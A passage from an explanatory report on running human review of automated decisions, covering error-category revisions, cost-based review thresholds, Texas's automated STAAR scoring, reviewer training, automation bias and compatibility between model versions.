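| Income from several apps | no code | 44 | no code | 90 |
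| Scanned document misread | no code | 0 | no code | 14 |
| Other | 16 | 8 | 60 | 8 |
| All remaining reasons | 204 | 204 | 138 | 138 |

App income caused 90 overrides this quarter, but reviewers had filed only 27 of them under "other". The recoding also shows that the figure for misread income rose slightly, from 144 last year to 150 this year. A manager who compared this year's 150 with last year's published figure of 180 would wrongly report a 17% fall.

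Staff still have to find out why the model mishandles app income, and whether it makes the same mistake in claims that no reviewer sees.

### Keeping old and new figures comparable

Health statisticians call this double coding a comparability or bridge-coding study. Anderson, Miniño and colleagues (2001), in *Comparability of Cause of Death Between ICD–9 and ICD–10*, carried one out when the United States adopted the tenth revision of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), with about 8,000 categories in place of about 5,000. They classified a large sample of death certificates from 1996 under both revisions. For each cause of death, they then calculated

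comparability ratio = deaths under the new revision / deaths under the old revision.

*Comparability Ratio*, an archived page from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), gives a ratio of 0.6982 for influenza and pneumonia. New coding rules therefore cut recorded deaths from these causes by 30%, although the number of people dying had not changed. One reason was that the rules more often treated pneumonia as a consequence of another illness, and coders then recorded that illness as the cause of death. For Alzheimer's disease, a table from the State of Michigan gives a ratio of 1.55.

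The agency's ratio for "income misread" is 144/180 = 0.8. Staff can multiply counts from nearby earlier quarters by 0.8 instead of rereading every file. App income has no ratio because its old count was zero. Staff have to estimate its earlier frequency from the recoded files, where it accounts for 44 of 400 overrides (11%). The CDC warns that a national ratio may not suit each age, race or sex group. Similarly, 0.8 may be too high for an office in a city with many couriers.

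Every record needs the version number of the taxonomy, and every new version needs a table that maps old categories to new ones. A computer can convert the old records when categories are merged, but when a category is split, people have to reread at least a sample, because an old record does not show which new category applies.

The European Commission published such a table for its 2025 revision and left earlier records under the old version. It kept the code for "hate speech" but changed the description to illegal incitement to violence and hatred based on protected characteristics. Anyone who counts that code across the change without checking the version may combine two definitions. *Overview of ICD-11 architecture and structure* describes how the latest revision of the ICD gives each concept a permanent identifier. An agency can guard against mixing definitions in the same way, keeping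 the identifier when it only rewords a label and creating a new one when the meaning changes.

Shared categories do not guarantee comparable figures, although the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports* presents its common categories as a way to compare platforms easily. Trujillo and colleagues found that LinkedIn's own report listed 4.01 million actions the company had taken on its own initiative under its terms, while the database contained only 0.15 million.

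A language model could recode old files cheaply, but staff should first test it on files that people have coded by hand. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a test in which researchers reversed the grading criterion but kept the conversation and the answer the same. The verdict should have reversed every time, but it did so in only 16.8% of cases with Gemma and 32.2% with LLaMA. Stronger models may do better, but a model that fails to apply a changed definition would make the old and new figures look more alike than they are.

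### When reviewers' criteria change

Reviewers can also change what a category means without anyone editing its definition. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) describe a related effect they call "criteria drift", in which people need criteria to grade AI outputs but change those criteria as they grade. They watched nine software practitioners design checks for a language model, most of whom worked on a task that involved extracting names from tweets.

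Some participants added criteria when they saw new kinds of mistakes, and others reinterpreted existing ones. Two at first rejected any answer containing anything other than proper nouns, but later wanted to accept answers in which most entries were proper nouns. Some went back to change earlier grades, while one gave bad grades just to stay consistent. The study was small and its sessions lasted about an hour, so it shows that criteria can change but not how often this happens among benefit reviewers.

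*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) asks whether such changes are genuine or only a reaction to the outputs people have seen. An agency's new criterion might correct an oversight, or it might excuse a mistake the model makes so often that reviewers have stopped minding. Staff can check by applying the criterion to older files from a different model version and asking whether they would still want it.

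An agency can measure changes in judgment by asking people to judge the same case twice. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) had 63 researchers rate the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart, without telling them they would see it again. The average rating rose by 0.44 points out of 10, which could be due to chance. Individual ratings were only moderately consistent, at 0.59 on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement.

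The researchers also rated ideas from an AI system, which Zhang and colleagues adjusted between rounds to match the first ratings. The system's apparent improvement disappeared once Zhang and colleagues allowed for how much each researcher's rating of the repeated idea had changed. Similarly, an agency can mix a few dozen old files into each year's work. If reviewers now choose "income misread" less often for those files, a fall in that category may not mean the model has improved.

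### How often to change the categories

The UN guidelines call for categories that are up to date but robust enough to last for some time. Anderson and colleagues describe new disease classifications as costly and often very disruptive to long-term statistics, though essential for keeping up with medicine. The United States used the ninth revision of the International Classification of Diseases for its death statistics for twenty years.

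An agency can change its categories more often than that, but each change takes time. At five minutes a file, recoding the 800 overrides in the example takes about 67 hours. Half a day of training for twenty reviewers takes another 80 hours. Most of this work is the same whether the agency adds one code or five, so it makes sense to collect small changes and introduce them together after the yearly review. If there are too few to justify the work, the agency can keep the current version.

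A change in the law or a serious new error should get a code and a new version number immediately. For less urgent cases, reviewers can choose "other" and add an agreed tag such as "app income". Staff can then count the suspected new type for a few months before deciding whether it needs its own category.

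## How are the thresholds for human review set and reset?

An organisation can calculate a sensible review threshold from four quantities: the risk that the automatic decision is wrong, the harm a wrong decision would cause, the share of errors that reviewers catch, and the cost of a review. All four can change after launch.

### When is a review worth its cost?

Let *p* be the probability that the automatic decision is wrong, *L* the cost of an error that nobody catches, *q* the share of errors that reviewers catch, and *r* the cost of one review. If the benefit agency lets the automatic decision stand, the expected cost is *pL*. If it refers the claim to a reviewer, it pays *r* and still bears the cost of the errors the reviewer misses, *p*(1 − *q*)*L*. Review is the cheaper choice when

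*r* + *p*(1 − *q*)*L* < *pL*, which simplifies to *p* × *q* × *L* > *r*.

The threshold is therefore *r*/(*qL*). Suppose a review costs $5 in staff time, an uncaught error costs $200, and reviewers catch 80% of errors. The agency should then refer claims with a risk above 5/(0.8 × 200), or about 3.1%, which is close to the 3% it already uses. Reviewing the cleaner's claim, with its 5% risk, prevents $8 of expected harm for $5. Reviewing a claim with a 1% risk would prevent only $1.60.

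The hardest number to agree on is *L*, because people dislike putting a price on a wrongly refused benefit. Managers can also work backwards from a threshold to find the value of *L* it implies. With the same reviewers, an agency that refers only claims above 10% is acting as if an uncaught error cost 5/(0.8 × 0.10) = $62.50. Managers who are unwilling to name a price may still recognize that $62.50 is too low.

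### What the formula leaves out

Reviewers sometimes overturn decisions that were right. If they do this to 1% of correct decisions, and each such mistake also costs $200, the benefit of a review has to cover that harm as well:

*pqL* > *r* + (1 − *p*) × 0.01 × 200.

The threshold then rises from 3.1% to 4.3%. An agency that ignores wrongful overrides will refer too many low-risk claims, and some claimants will be worse off because a reviewer wrongly overrode the automated decision.

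A single value of *L* also hides large differences between people. A wrong refusal might cost someone with savings $200 and someone about to miss the rent $600. At $600, the threshold falls to about 1%. The agency can easily set a lower threshold for refusals than for grants, since it knows what the model recommended. Setting thresholds by personal circumstances is harder because it may require sensitive data and a legal basis for treating groups differently. But a uniform threshold is not neutral either if the same mistake does three times as much damage to one group.

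Some claims must go to a person regardless of the formula's result. If a claimant has a legal right to have a person reconsider a decision, that right applies whether the risk of error is 0.1% or 10%.

The formula also assumes that the agency can buy as many reviews as it wants at $5 each. Suppose 1,600 claims a month exceed the threshold but the reviewers have time for only 1,000. If every review takes equally long, they should review the 1,000 claims with the highest values of *p* × *q* × *L*. If the lowest-ranked of these has a 5% risk, the agency is acting as if a review cost 0.05 × 0.8 × 200 = $8. As long as the agency can hire people to do more reviews at $5 each, the shortage costs it more than the extra staff would.

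### Weak reviewers raise the threshold

If reviewers catch only half of the errors, the threshold rises to 5/(0.5 × 200) = 5%. A manager who follows the formula would therefore send reviewers fewer claims when they catch fewer errors. This is correct if *q* is fixed, since a check that often misses the error isn't worth $5 when the risk is low. But the agency can change *q*, which the formula doesn't take into account.

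Suppose the agency receives 1,000 claims a month with a 4% risk of error and another 1,000 with a 10% risk.

| What the agency does | Cost of reviews | Cost of uncaught errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers catch 80%, and see both groups | $10,000 | $5,600 | $15,600 |
| Reviewers catch 50%, and see both groups | $10,000 | $14,000 | $24,000 |
| Reviewers catch 50%, and see only the 10% group | $5,000 | $18,000 | $23,000 |

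Once the reviewers have slipped to 50%, raising the threshold saves $1,000 a month, while getting them back to 80% saves $8,400. The agency could spend up to $7,400 a month on training or on more time per file before raising the threshold became the better option.

Setting the threshold properly requires a recent estimate of *q*, the share of errors that reviewers catch, which staff can get by testing reviewers on cases with known answers. If *q* has fallen, staff also need to know why. Sending reviewers fewer claims may help if they are missing errors because they have four minutes for a file that needs ten, but it won't help if they have never learned to read the new rent agreements. Staff also need separate figures for each type of error, because an overall *q* of 70% would not reveal that reviewers catch 90% of misread incomes but only 20% of misread scanned documents, and so need training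 on the documents.

### How an unchanged threshold refers the wrong claims

The formula requires the true probability of error, but the agency has only the model's score, which can drift away from that probability while the threshold stays at 3%.

Suppose 1,000 claims have a score of 2% and another 1,000 have a score of 4%. At launch, both scores match the share of recommendations that are wrong. Then claims from people with several delivery-app incomes join the first group, and its error rate rises to 4%. Employers of people in the second group adopt a clearer payslip that labels back payments, and that group's error rate drops to 2%.

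The system still decides the first group automatically, which costs $8,000 in errors, compared with a total of $6,600 if reviewers checked it. It still sends the second group to reviewers, at a total cost of $5,800, compared with $4,000 for automatic decisions. The agency therefore loses $3,200 a month. Its staff will not notice if they look only at the average error rate, because 60 of the 2,000 recommendations are wrong, the same number as at launch. They have to group audited claims by score and compare the predicted and observed error rates in each group, especially near the threshold.

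The next step depends on the pattern. If every score is half what it should be, they can double the scores or halve the threshold. Neither would work in this example, because the model now ranks the safer claims as riskier. A threshold of 1.5% would send the delivery-app claims to review but would keep the needless reviews. The claims in these groups need new scores, and the model may need retraining.

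The mix of claims can also change while the scores stay accurate. In a recession, more claims may score 4%, and each still warrants a review, so the queue grows even though the threshold is still right.

Replacing the model can change referrals much more abruptly. In *Evaluating Enterprise Analytics Agents*, Kolli, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested two configurations of an AI system that answers business questions at an online marketplace. Early refusals fell from 73% with the weaker configuration to 0% with the stronger one. But when they asked the stronger configuration each of 50 questions three times, it changed its choice of data or its interpretation of the question for 41 of them. A company that sent reviewers only the questions the system declined would have had none to send after switching to the stronger configuration, even though many unreliable answers still needed checking.

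### How Texas sent test answers to people in 2024

Texas uses a review threshold when it marks written answers in its school tests, the State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness (STAAR). In December 2023 the state began using a scoring engine, software that imitates the marks people gave to earlier answers. The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* covers 9.69 million answers from the spring reading and language arts tests. The engine scored all of them, and people also scored 28.2% without seeing the engine's result. When a person scored an answer, the person's score was final.

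The Texas Education Agency sent about 9.6% of the answers to human scorers at random, 2.3% because the wording or the scores looked unusual, and 16.4% because of low confidence. For the low-confidence group, a statistical model estimated how likely the automated score was to match a person's, and the agency referred answers below the 10th percentile. According to the agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023), these answers often lie on the border between two marks.

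A percentile cutoff fixes the share of answers referred to a person, whatever the engine's error rate. If the engine became twice as inaccurate on every question and the agency recalculated the percentiles, a 10% cutoff would still refer a tenth of the answers. This makes the workload easy to plan, but the risk can still change. The total referred exceeded 10% because the agency rebuilt the engine shortly after the test, using some of the first answers that people had scored. It then rescored everything, and an answer went to a person if either version had low confidence in it.

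The engine was less reliable at scoring the answers that fell under the cutoff for review. The table gives the average share of short answers on which two scores matched exactly.

| Short answers | Engine and final human score | Two people |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 87.1% | 84.8% |
| Low-confidence answers | 72.5% | 78.9% |

People also found the low-confidence answers harder to score, so referring an answer to a person made its score somewhat better but still uncertain. The comparison probably makes the engine look slightly better than it is, because an expert settled the final score when two people disagreed.

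Human review added almost nothing on some questions, though this isn't visible in the averages. On one ninth-grade question, the engine matched the final human score on 95.1% of low-confidence answers, while two people matched each other on 94.6%. On a tenth-grade question, the engine matched the final score on 59.6% and two people matched each other on 76.6%. The agency sent more than 70,000 low-confidence answers to human scorers for each question. A separate cutoff for each question would have let it move scorers from the ninth-grade question to the tenth-grade one.

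A cutoff can send more essays to people than intended. For the seventh-grade essay, people scored 24.3% of about 395,000 essays because the engine's confidence was low. The two versions of the engine would have flagged at most 20% together if each had flagged the intended 10%. At least one must therefore have flagged over 12%, and people scored at least 17,000 more low-confidence essays than the design allowed. The agency had set the original version's cutoff using essays from a 2022 field test, and the rebuilt version's using a few hundred early essays from 2024. Neither group matched the full set of 2024 essays closely enough to keep the share at 10%. The extra work wasn't necessarily wasted, since the engine agreed with people less often on the low-confidence essays than on the randomly selected ones.

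On a third-grade reading question marked from 0 to 2, the scoring engine's average mark was 0.05 points higher than human markers' in the early test data. In the full random sample the gap was 0.10 points, close to the agency's limit. The early data consisted mainly of answers on which two people had agreed, and these are probably easier to score. An organisation that tests its threshold on clear cases will likewise underestimate how far its system's decisions differ from people's.

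### Errors in decisions that nobody reviews

When an organisation raises its threshold, it records fewer errors. Suppose the benefit agency's reviewers catch 80% of errors, and the agency stops sending them the 1,000 claims a month with a 4% risk of error. Reviewers had been finding 32 of the 40 errors in those claims each month. The log now shows 32 fewer overrides a month, which looks like progress, but the number of wrong decisions on those claims that reach claimants rises from 8 to 40.

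In *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI*, Seck (2026) defines a "silent error" as a wrong decision that takes effect without any signal for human review. He tested AI systems on appeals against health insurers' refusals to approve treatment. Two standard designs each made five or six silent errors in eleven cases. Seck's own design made none, because its errors went to a person before taking effect.

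An audit sample can reveal silent errors. If it finds none, staff can use the rule of three to estimate how high the error rate might still be. With a true error rate of *p*, the chance of finding no errors in *n* randomly chosen cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−*np*) if *p* is small. This chance falls to 5% when *np* is about 3, so after *n* cases without an error, the organisation can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/*n*.

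With no errors in 300 cases, the upper limit on the error rate is about 1%, so an agency that makes 10,000 automatic decisions a month could be getting almost 100 of them wrong. For Seck's eleven cases, the exact calculation gives a limit of about 24%. Even if the eleven were a random sample, his result is compatible with a silent error in nearly a quarter of such appeals. The rule also assumes that the auditors recognise every error. If they miss one in five, the limit for 300 clean cases rises to 1.25%.

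The sample must include every kind of automatic decision. In Texas, the random sample of about 10% served as an audit of the engine, but it left out essays that the engine scored zero under fixed rules. These were essays of eight words or fewer, essays that copied at least 80% of their text from the test materials, blank answers, refusals such as "I don't know" and a few other cases. They made up about 10% of all essays, or more than 300,000, and nearly 16% of third-grade essays. The Texas Education Agency did not send them to people, so no person saw them unless someone asked for a rescore. Most probably deserved zero, but the routine check could not show how many did not.

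Checking can also show where human review is unnecessary. The agency sent answers that contained mostly unfamiliar words to reviewers, who gave a zero to 97–100% of them, depending on the question. It therefore considered letting the engine score these answers alone. If it does, it should still send reviewers a small random share, or it will not notice when the pattern changes.

Some automatic decisions have no confidence score, so a low-confidence cutoff cannot refer them for human review. Texas Public Radio's *After rescoring STAAR exams, 11 Texas districts seeing A-F grades improve* (2026) describes a check of more than 1.6 million exams in which about 27,200 students gained credit. They gained it for typed answers of a word or a short phrase, which the scoring engine does not handle. The state education agency found these answers through its annual review, in which experts looked for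 answers that the original marking rules had not anticipated, such as "ferst" for "first".

### What changed in Texas in 2025 and 2026

In September 2025 the Texas legislature added a referral rule based on how a score affects the student's result. According to the Texas Education Agency's *House Bill 8 Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), the state must automatically rescore written answers in reading and language arts if one more point would lift the student to the next performance level. The requirement starts in the 2027–28 school year, when a new testing programme replaces STAAR. The agency began earlier, with essays from the December 2025 tests, according to its *Automatic ECR Rescoring for Students One Point from the Next Performance Level*.

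In the formula, the engine's cutoff selects for a high *p* and the legislature's rule selects for a high *L*. One point makes little difference to most students, but for some it decides whether they pass or have to take a remedial class. But the rule gives a second scoring only to students just below a level, not to those just above it. Two careful people often give different marks, so some students will move up by chance, and none will move down to balance them.

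Requests to rescore the reading tests also grew, from 2,758 in spring 2024 to 21,620 in 2025 and 64,489 in 2026, according to Menchaca's *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year* (2026). People raised more than 13,300 of the 2026 scores, about 21% of those submitted. *STAAR Rescoring Requests Spike After Schools Question Computer Grading* (San Angelo LIVE!, 2026) reports that scores changed for fewer than 0.5% of all open-ended reading answers.

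Neither the 21% that critics can quote nor the 0.5% that the state can quote is an error rate. Schools choose which answers to submit, so the 21% comes from the answers they thought most likely to go up. The 0.5% in effect treats every answer that wasn't rescored as correctly marked. Longview News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025) reports that a rescore cannot lower a mark, so neither figure includes marks that are too high. It also reports that a request costs $50 if the mark stays the same. A school principal in Dallas doubted that his students' parents, most of whom have low incomes, would risk the money. In July 2025, a court that rejected a challenge by school districts pointed out that a rescore can show whether the engine and a person agreed, "but not necessarily which one was 'right'".

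People had given the original score in 42% of the corrections in 2026, although they score only about a quarter of answers. This shows that the next person would often change a score given after referral. People may still be no less accurate than the engine, because they get the borderline answers.

Staff can use even a biased sample to decide where to look. In 2025, about 70% of the third-grade tests that schools submitted came back with higher marks, compared with 28% across all grades. In Dallas, 85% of about 450 third-grade tests went up, nearly 40% of them by at least four points out of ten. Schools might have chosen their third-grade cases more carefully, but the gap is large enough to justify reviewing a random sample of third-grade essays, including those the engine scored with high confidence.

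The Texas Education Agency told The Austin Chronicle (*Making the Grade*) that if the engine does not match human scoring well enough, it pauses scoring, reprograms the engine and rescores the affected answers. As of July 2026, the latest study of the engine listed in the agency's *Technical Digest* was still the one from spring 2024. Parents and schools therefore have no comparable published figures for checking whether the low-confidence cutoff worked as well in the next two years.

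### Who may move a threshold

A manager can quickly shorten a long review queue by raising the threshold. Suppose the benefit agency has 1,600 claims a month with an error risk above 3%, but only enough reviewers for 1,000. Raising the threshold to 5% releases 600 claims with an average risk of 4%. These contain about 24 errors, of which reviewers would have caught about 19. The agency saves $3,000 in reviews and causes about $3,800 in extra harm, but the manager's figures show only that the queue has gone.

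This may still be the right decision for a few weeks, because waiting also harms claimants. A person who can't pay the rent may be better off with a quick decision that has a 4% risk of error than with a careful one next month. But someone has to make that comparison openly, and it should not be a manager who is judged on the length of the queue. The threshold's named owner should be someone who answers for wrong decisions as well as delays and costs.

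Before agreeing, the owner can ask staff to rerun last month's claims with the proposed threshold. They would list the claims that would no longer go to a reviewer, check a random sample of them in full and estimate how many errors would have reached claimants. A temporary change needs an end date, after which the old threshold returns unless the owner renews the change. Lowering a threshold needs the same care, because the extra claims may leave reviewers less time for each file and reduce *q*.

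A target for the amount of review can also change the threshold. The Texas Education Agency aims to send at least 25% of answers to people. In its 2024 study, it considered using only the rebuilt engine to identify low-confidence answers for referral, which would have reduced the number referred. To stay at 25%, it proposed to examine either a higher low-confidence cutoff or a larger random sample. A higher cutoff lets people correct more doubtful scores, while a larger random sample gives a better estimate of how often the engine is wrong. The choice should depend on whether correction or estimation is lacking, which the 25% target does not show.

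The agency was open about its later switch to automatic rescoring. It told school districts when the new rule had started and which results would arrive late, and promised them a file with each affected student's original and updated essay scores (Texas Education Agency, 2026). Anyone with such a file can count how many decisions a new referral rule changed.

An organisation can also change which claims go to a reviewer without editing the threshold. The software may approve any claim that has waited ten days, or a supplier may rescale the scores so that 3% no longer means what it did. Staff can catch both by tracking how many claims in each score range reach a reviewer. If the threshold is 3% but no reviewer read a third of the claims scored at 4%, the agency is not applying its stated threshold.

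## What must reviewers learn, and what must they relearn after a model update?

Reviewers must be able to decide a case without the model, know where the model tends to fail, and have the authority to overrule it. An update can suddenly make their knowledge of the model's failures wrong, but it does not change the law or the meaning of a payslip. Training has improved people's decisions in some experiments and made no difference in others, so an organisation needs to test whether its own course works.

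### An onboarding programme in five parts

New reviewers learn the legal and factual standard before they see the model. At the benefit agency, they learn what counts as income, which documents prove a tenancy and what to do when evidence is missing. They then decide old claims from the files alone. A trainee who can't tell that a back payment is a one-off won't notice when the model treats it as regular income.

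Some evidence supports teaching the task first. Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, reanalysed five earlier experiments, including one in which 258 people planned trips with help from an AI system. On the problems where the system's advice was wrong, people had the right answer 47.3% of the time before they saw the advice and 45.7% afterwards. Final scores ranged from 21% to 72% across the six groups, but most of that difference existed before anyone saw the advice.

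Trainees next learn the model's known failures. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes a "human-AI card" that includes these. The card lists the model's inputs, outputs and training data, the average accuracy of the model and of people, and the cases where the model is more or less accurate than its average. One card described a model that looks for traffic lights in blurred road photos. The model was right 78% of the time overall, but 90% when a photo had more than five lights and 62% when it had one to four. The agency's card would warn about back payments. It should also list what the model does better than people, such as adding up irregular wages, so that reviewers can spend their time on the rent agreement instead of checking those sums.

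After the card, reviewers work through practice cases with answers. In the lessons that Mozannar and colleagues designed, a trainee decides a case with the model's output on screen and then learns whether they and the model were right. The trainee then sees a description of the wider group of cases it belongs to, more examples, and how accurate people and the model are on that group. At the end, trainees repeat the lessons they got wrong. The agency could start one lesson with the cleaner's claim and continue with ten other back payments, including some that the model read correctly.

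A qualifying test has to include correct recommendations as well as wrong ones, or a trainee could pass by rejecting everything. People who handle one kind well can be worse at the other. In an experiment on judging art that Liu reanalysed, people who did better when the AI was wrong tended to do worse when it was right. The test should also record the trainee's answer before showing the recommendation. Otherwise nobody can tell whether a wrong final answer came from the recommendation or from not knowing the rules.

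Short tests are unreliable. Suppose a test includes ten wrong recommendations and trainees must catch at least eight. A trainee who catches half of such errors in the long run has a 5% chance of passing, but one who catches 80%, the rate on which the agency based its review threshold, has a 32% chance of failing. With twenty wrong recommendations and a pass mark of fourteen, the weaker trainee has a 6% chance of passing and the better one a 9% chance of failing. Trainees who fail should get another attempt with new files.

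The last part of the training covers reviewers' authority to disagree with the model, which depends on how the job is set up as much as on the course. The software must let reviewers change a decision without a supervisor's permission, and the agency must not count overrides against them. During onboarding, each trainee can override a recommendation, enter the reason and follow what happens to the claim. Trainees should also learn whom to tell if they suspect the model keeps making the same mistake.

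### What British guidance and EU law ask for

In *Human review*, part of an audit toolkit, the British regulator ICO expects reviewers to have appropriate knowledge, experience, authority and independence to challenge decisions. Article 26 of the EU's AI Act requires an organisation that uses a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority", and to support them. Articles 13 and 14 require the system's provider to explain its limits and design it so that these people can understand, override and stop it. These duties, like those in Article 9, do not apply yet.

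| Part of onboarding | ICO toolkit | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Legal and factual standard | appropriate qualifications, knowledge and experience | necessary competence and training |
| The model's known failures | "adequate training", with no list of contents | provider explains accuracy and limits; overseers must be able to understand them and stay aware of automation bias |
| Practice cases with answers | no requirement; suggests standard procedures and checklists | no requirement |
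| Qualifying test | no requirement; suggests "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information | no requirement |
| Authority to disagree | independence, influence on senior decisions, reporting lines in job descriptions | authority, support, and the ability to disregard or reverse the output |

The ICO also expects organisations to give reviewers a manageable caseload, without which even excellent training is of little use. The AI Act is more useful to an organisation that buys its model, because the supplier usually knows more about the model's failures than the buyer could find out alone.

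Neither text specifies how to prove that a reviewer is competent, or requires new training after a model update. The EDPS does want organisations to re-evaluate oversight after every update. An organisation could count a slide presentation and an attendance list as training under either text. Experiments give a better idea of what training can achieve.

### Does training help people catch errors?

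Mozannar and colleagues tested their lessons on people they recruited online, with about 50 in each group. Each participant looked for traffic lights in 20 blurred photos.

| Traffic-light task | Share correct |
|---|---|
| People alone | 78.5% |
| Model alone | 79.0% |
| People with the model, no lessons | 77.2% |
| People with the model, after a simpler course | 80.4% |
| People with the model, after the full lessons | 82.6% |

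The full lessons raised accuracy by 5.4 percentage points compared with using the model without training. Trained participants accepted the model's answer with a click more often (25.5% of the time, against 16.5% for untrained participants) and decided faster, so the lessons had not made them more suspicious of the model in general. They seem to have learned when to use it.

The simpler course gave practice and feedback but did not explain each wider group of cases, and it used a different method to find the groups. It was not clearly better than no lessons, but its result was only 2.2 points below the full lessons' result. The standard error of that difference was about 1.9 points, so the study can't establish which features of the lessons mattered.

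In a second task, participants answered multiple-choice questions with help from GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model. They got 75.0% right without lessons and 74.4% with them. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5's written explanations often expressed uncertainty, so people could already see when to be careful, but they did not test this. If they are right, lessons should help most with errors that come without any warning, such as reporting a back payment as regular income with no sign of doubt.

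Even the untrained participants in both tasks had seen the human-AI card, a one-page summary, so the comparison measures what the lessons added to it. The card and lessons together could have a larger effect. Participants took the test straight after the lessons, so the results don't show how much an agency's reviewers will remember in six months.

People don't always draw the intended rule from examples. The 2023 lessons state the rule outright, but in an earlier experiment, *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag, 2021) asked online workers to write down a lesson after each practice question. Only about half correctly worked out where the AI failed, and those people performed better afterwards. They might have done so anyway, since people who can work out a hidden rule may also be good at the task. Still, asking trainees to write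 the rule down takes a minute and lets an instructor see who has missed it.

A course can also improve how well people judge their own performance without improving their decisions. Liu reanalysed an experiment in which 249 people solved logic problems with AI help, some of them after a tutorial. Among people who had misjudged their own performance, the tutorial reduced the misjudgment by about a third. But it had no clear effect on how often participants were right when the AI was wrong (an estimated fall of 1.4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 8.9 to a rise of 6.0). An agency that judges its course by asking trainees how well they understand their own limits could therefore see an improvement even if the trainees miss as many errors as before.

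### Automation bias in trained professionals

Professional experience gives only partial protection against automation bias. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms using suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of the least experienced radiologists fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and that of the most experienced fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. This bias appeared after only ten correct suggestions, and a reviewer at the agency may see hundreds before an important error.

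*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan of 44 doctors who had already taken 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six invented patients and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3% on average, against 84.9% for those with unaltered advice, and the difference was 14 points after statistical adjustment. If the whole loss came from the three patients with flawed advice, scores on those patients fell by about 28 points on average. NEJM Clinician, a digest for doctors, reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the flawed advice probably lowered scores by more than this among the doctors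 who read it.

The trial shows that doctors can still be vulnerable to bad advice after 20 hours of training, but not whether the training made them less vulnerable. Every participant had taken the course, and the groups differed only in the quality of the advice. Measuring the course's effect would have required a group of untrained doctors. If flawed advice had lowered untrained doctors' scores by 25 points, the course would have prevented 11 points of that loss. A 14-point drop would mean the course had prevented nothing, and an 8-point drop would mean it had made matters worse.

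The agency could run the missing comparison the next time it hires reviewers. It would randomly choose half of them to start the lessons on the model a week later than the rest, and give everyone the same test files before the delayed group starts. With ten people in each group, only a large effect would be visible, but the agency can combine these results with those from later rounds of hiring.

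Teaching reviewers to distrust all of the model's advice would be a mistake. LUMS, a university in Lahore, reports a related trial in which doctors scored 71% with GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, and 43% with conventional resources. The preprint, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, reports that these doctors had also had AI training. They would have lost this large benefit if they had ignored the model's good advice.

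A warning at the moment of decision may help reviewers in ways that a course can't. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested one in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Their 72 doctors, all with AI training, assessed six patients using advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained planted errors for three of the patients. Half of the doctors also saw how accurate ChatGPT generally is, and an accuracy rating and coloured traffic light for each recommendation. The rating was the average of scores from three other language models. Doctors who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

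The doctors saw both cues together, so the trial can't separate the effect of the general accuracy figure from that of the traffic light. The light also gives information about the particular patient, which no course can provide in advance. It may work less well in ordinary use, because the researchers planted the errors in the trial and the other three models were unlikely to make the same ones. If four models all misread the same blurred rent agreement, the light will be green, and the reviewer may trust the wrong answer even more.

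The effect of an AI label on reviewers' corrections can also depend on the direction of the error. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave teachers a piece of student work with a deliberately wrong mark. They told some teachers that a person had given the mark and others that an AI system had. When the mark was too harsh, teachers' corrected marks were 22% further from the fair mark if the label named AI rather than a person. When the mark was too lenient, the label made no detectable difference. The teachers attributed more ability and responsibility to an AI that marked harshly, which statistically explained over half of the effect. The evidence for this explanation is weaker because the researchers did not randomise teachers' beliefs about the AI's ability.

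Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* adds that the experiment involved more than 1,300 teachers in Greece. Younger teachers, those with postgraduate degrees and those who felt confident with technology were the least likely to challenge a harsh AI mark. An agency that chooses reviewers because they are comfortable with software may therefore get the people who most need the training.

A wrongly refused benefit resembles a harsh mark. If reviewers react as the teachers did, they will correct fewer wrong refusals when the model made them than when a colleague did, but will correct its wrong payments as usual. The agency should include plenty of wrong refusals in the practice cases and report the two kinds of error separately in the test. It could also hide the label, as DWP does.

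### How a better model can make reviewers worse

Training reviewers on a model's failures is useful only while the model keeps failing on the same kinds of cases. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who uses a system that predicts which patients will return to hospital. The system is 95% accurate, and after a year she has learned to trust it for elderly patients. The developer then releases a version that is 98% accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients. Unless somebody tells her, she will keep trusting it for those patients.

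Bansal and colleagues measure this with a compatibility score. Of the cases that the old model got right, it is the share that the new model also gets right:

compatibility score = cases both models get right / cases the old model gets right.

Suppose the agency tests two versions on 1,000 of its most difficult claims.

| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 740 | 60 | 800 |
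| Old model wrong | 110 | 90 | 200 |
| Total | 850 | 150 | 1,000 |

Accuracy rises from 80% to 85%, but the compatibility score is 740/800 = 0.925, so the model makes 60 new errors on claims where reviewers had learned to trust it.

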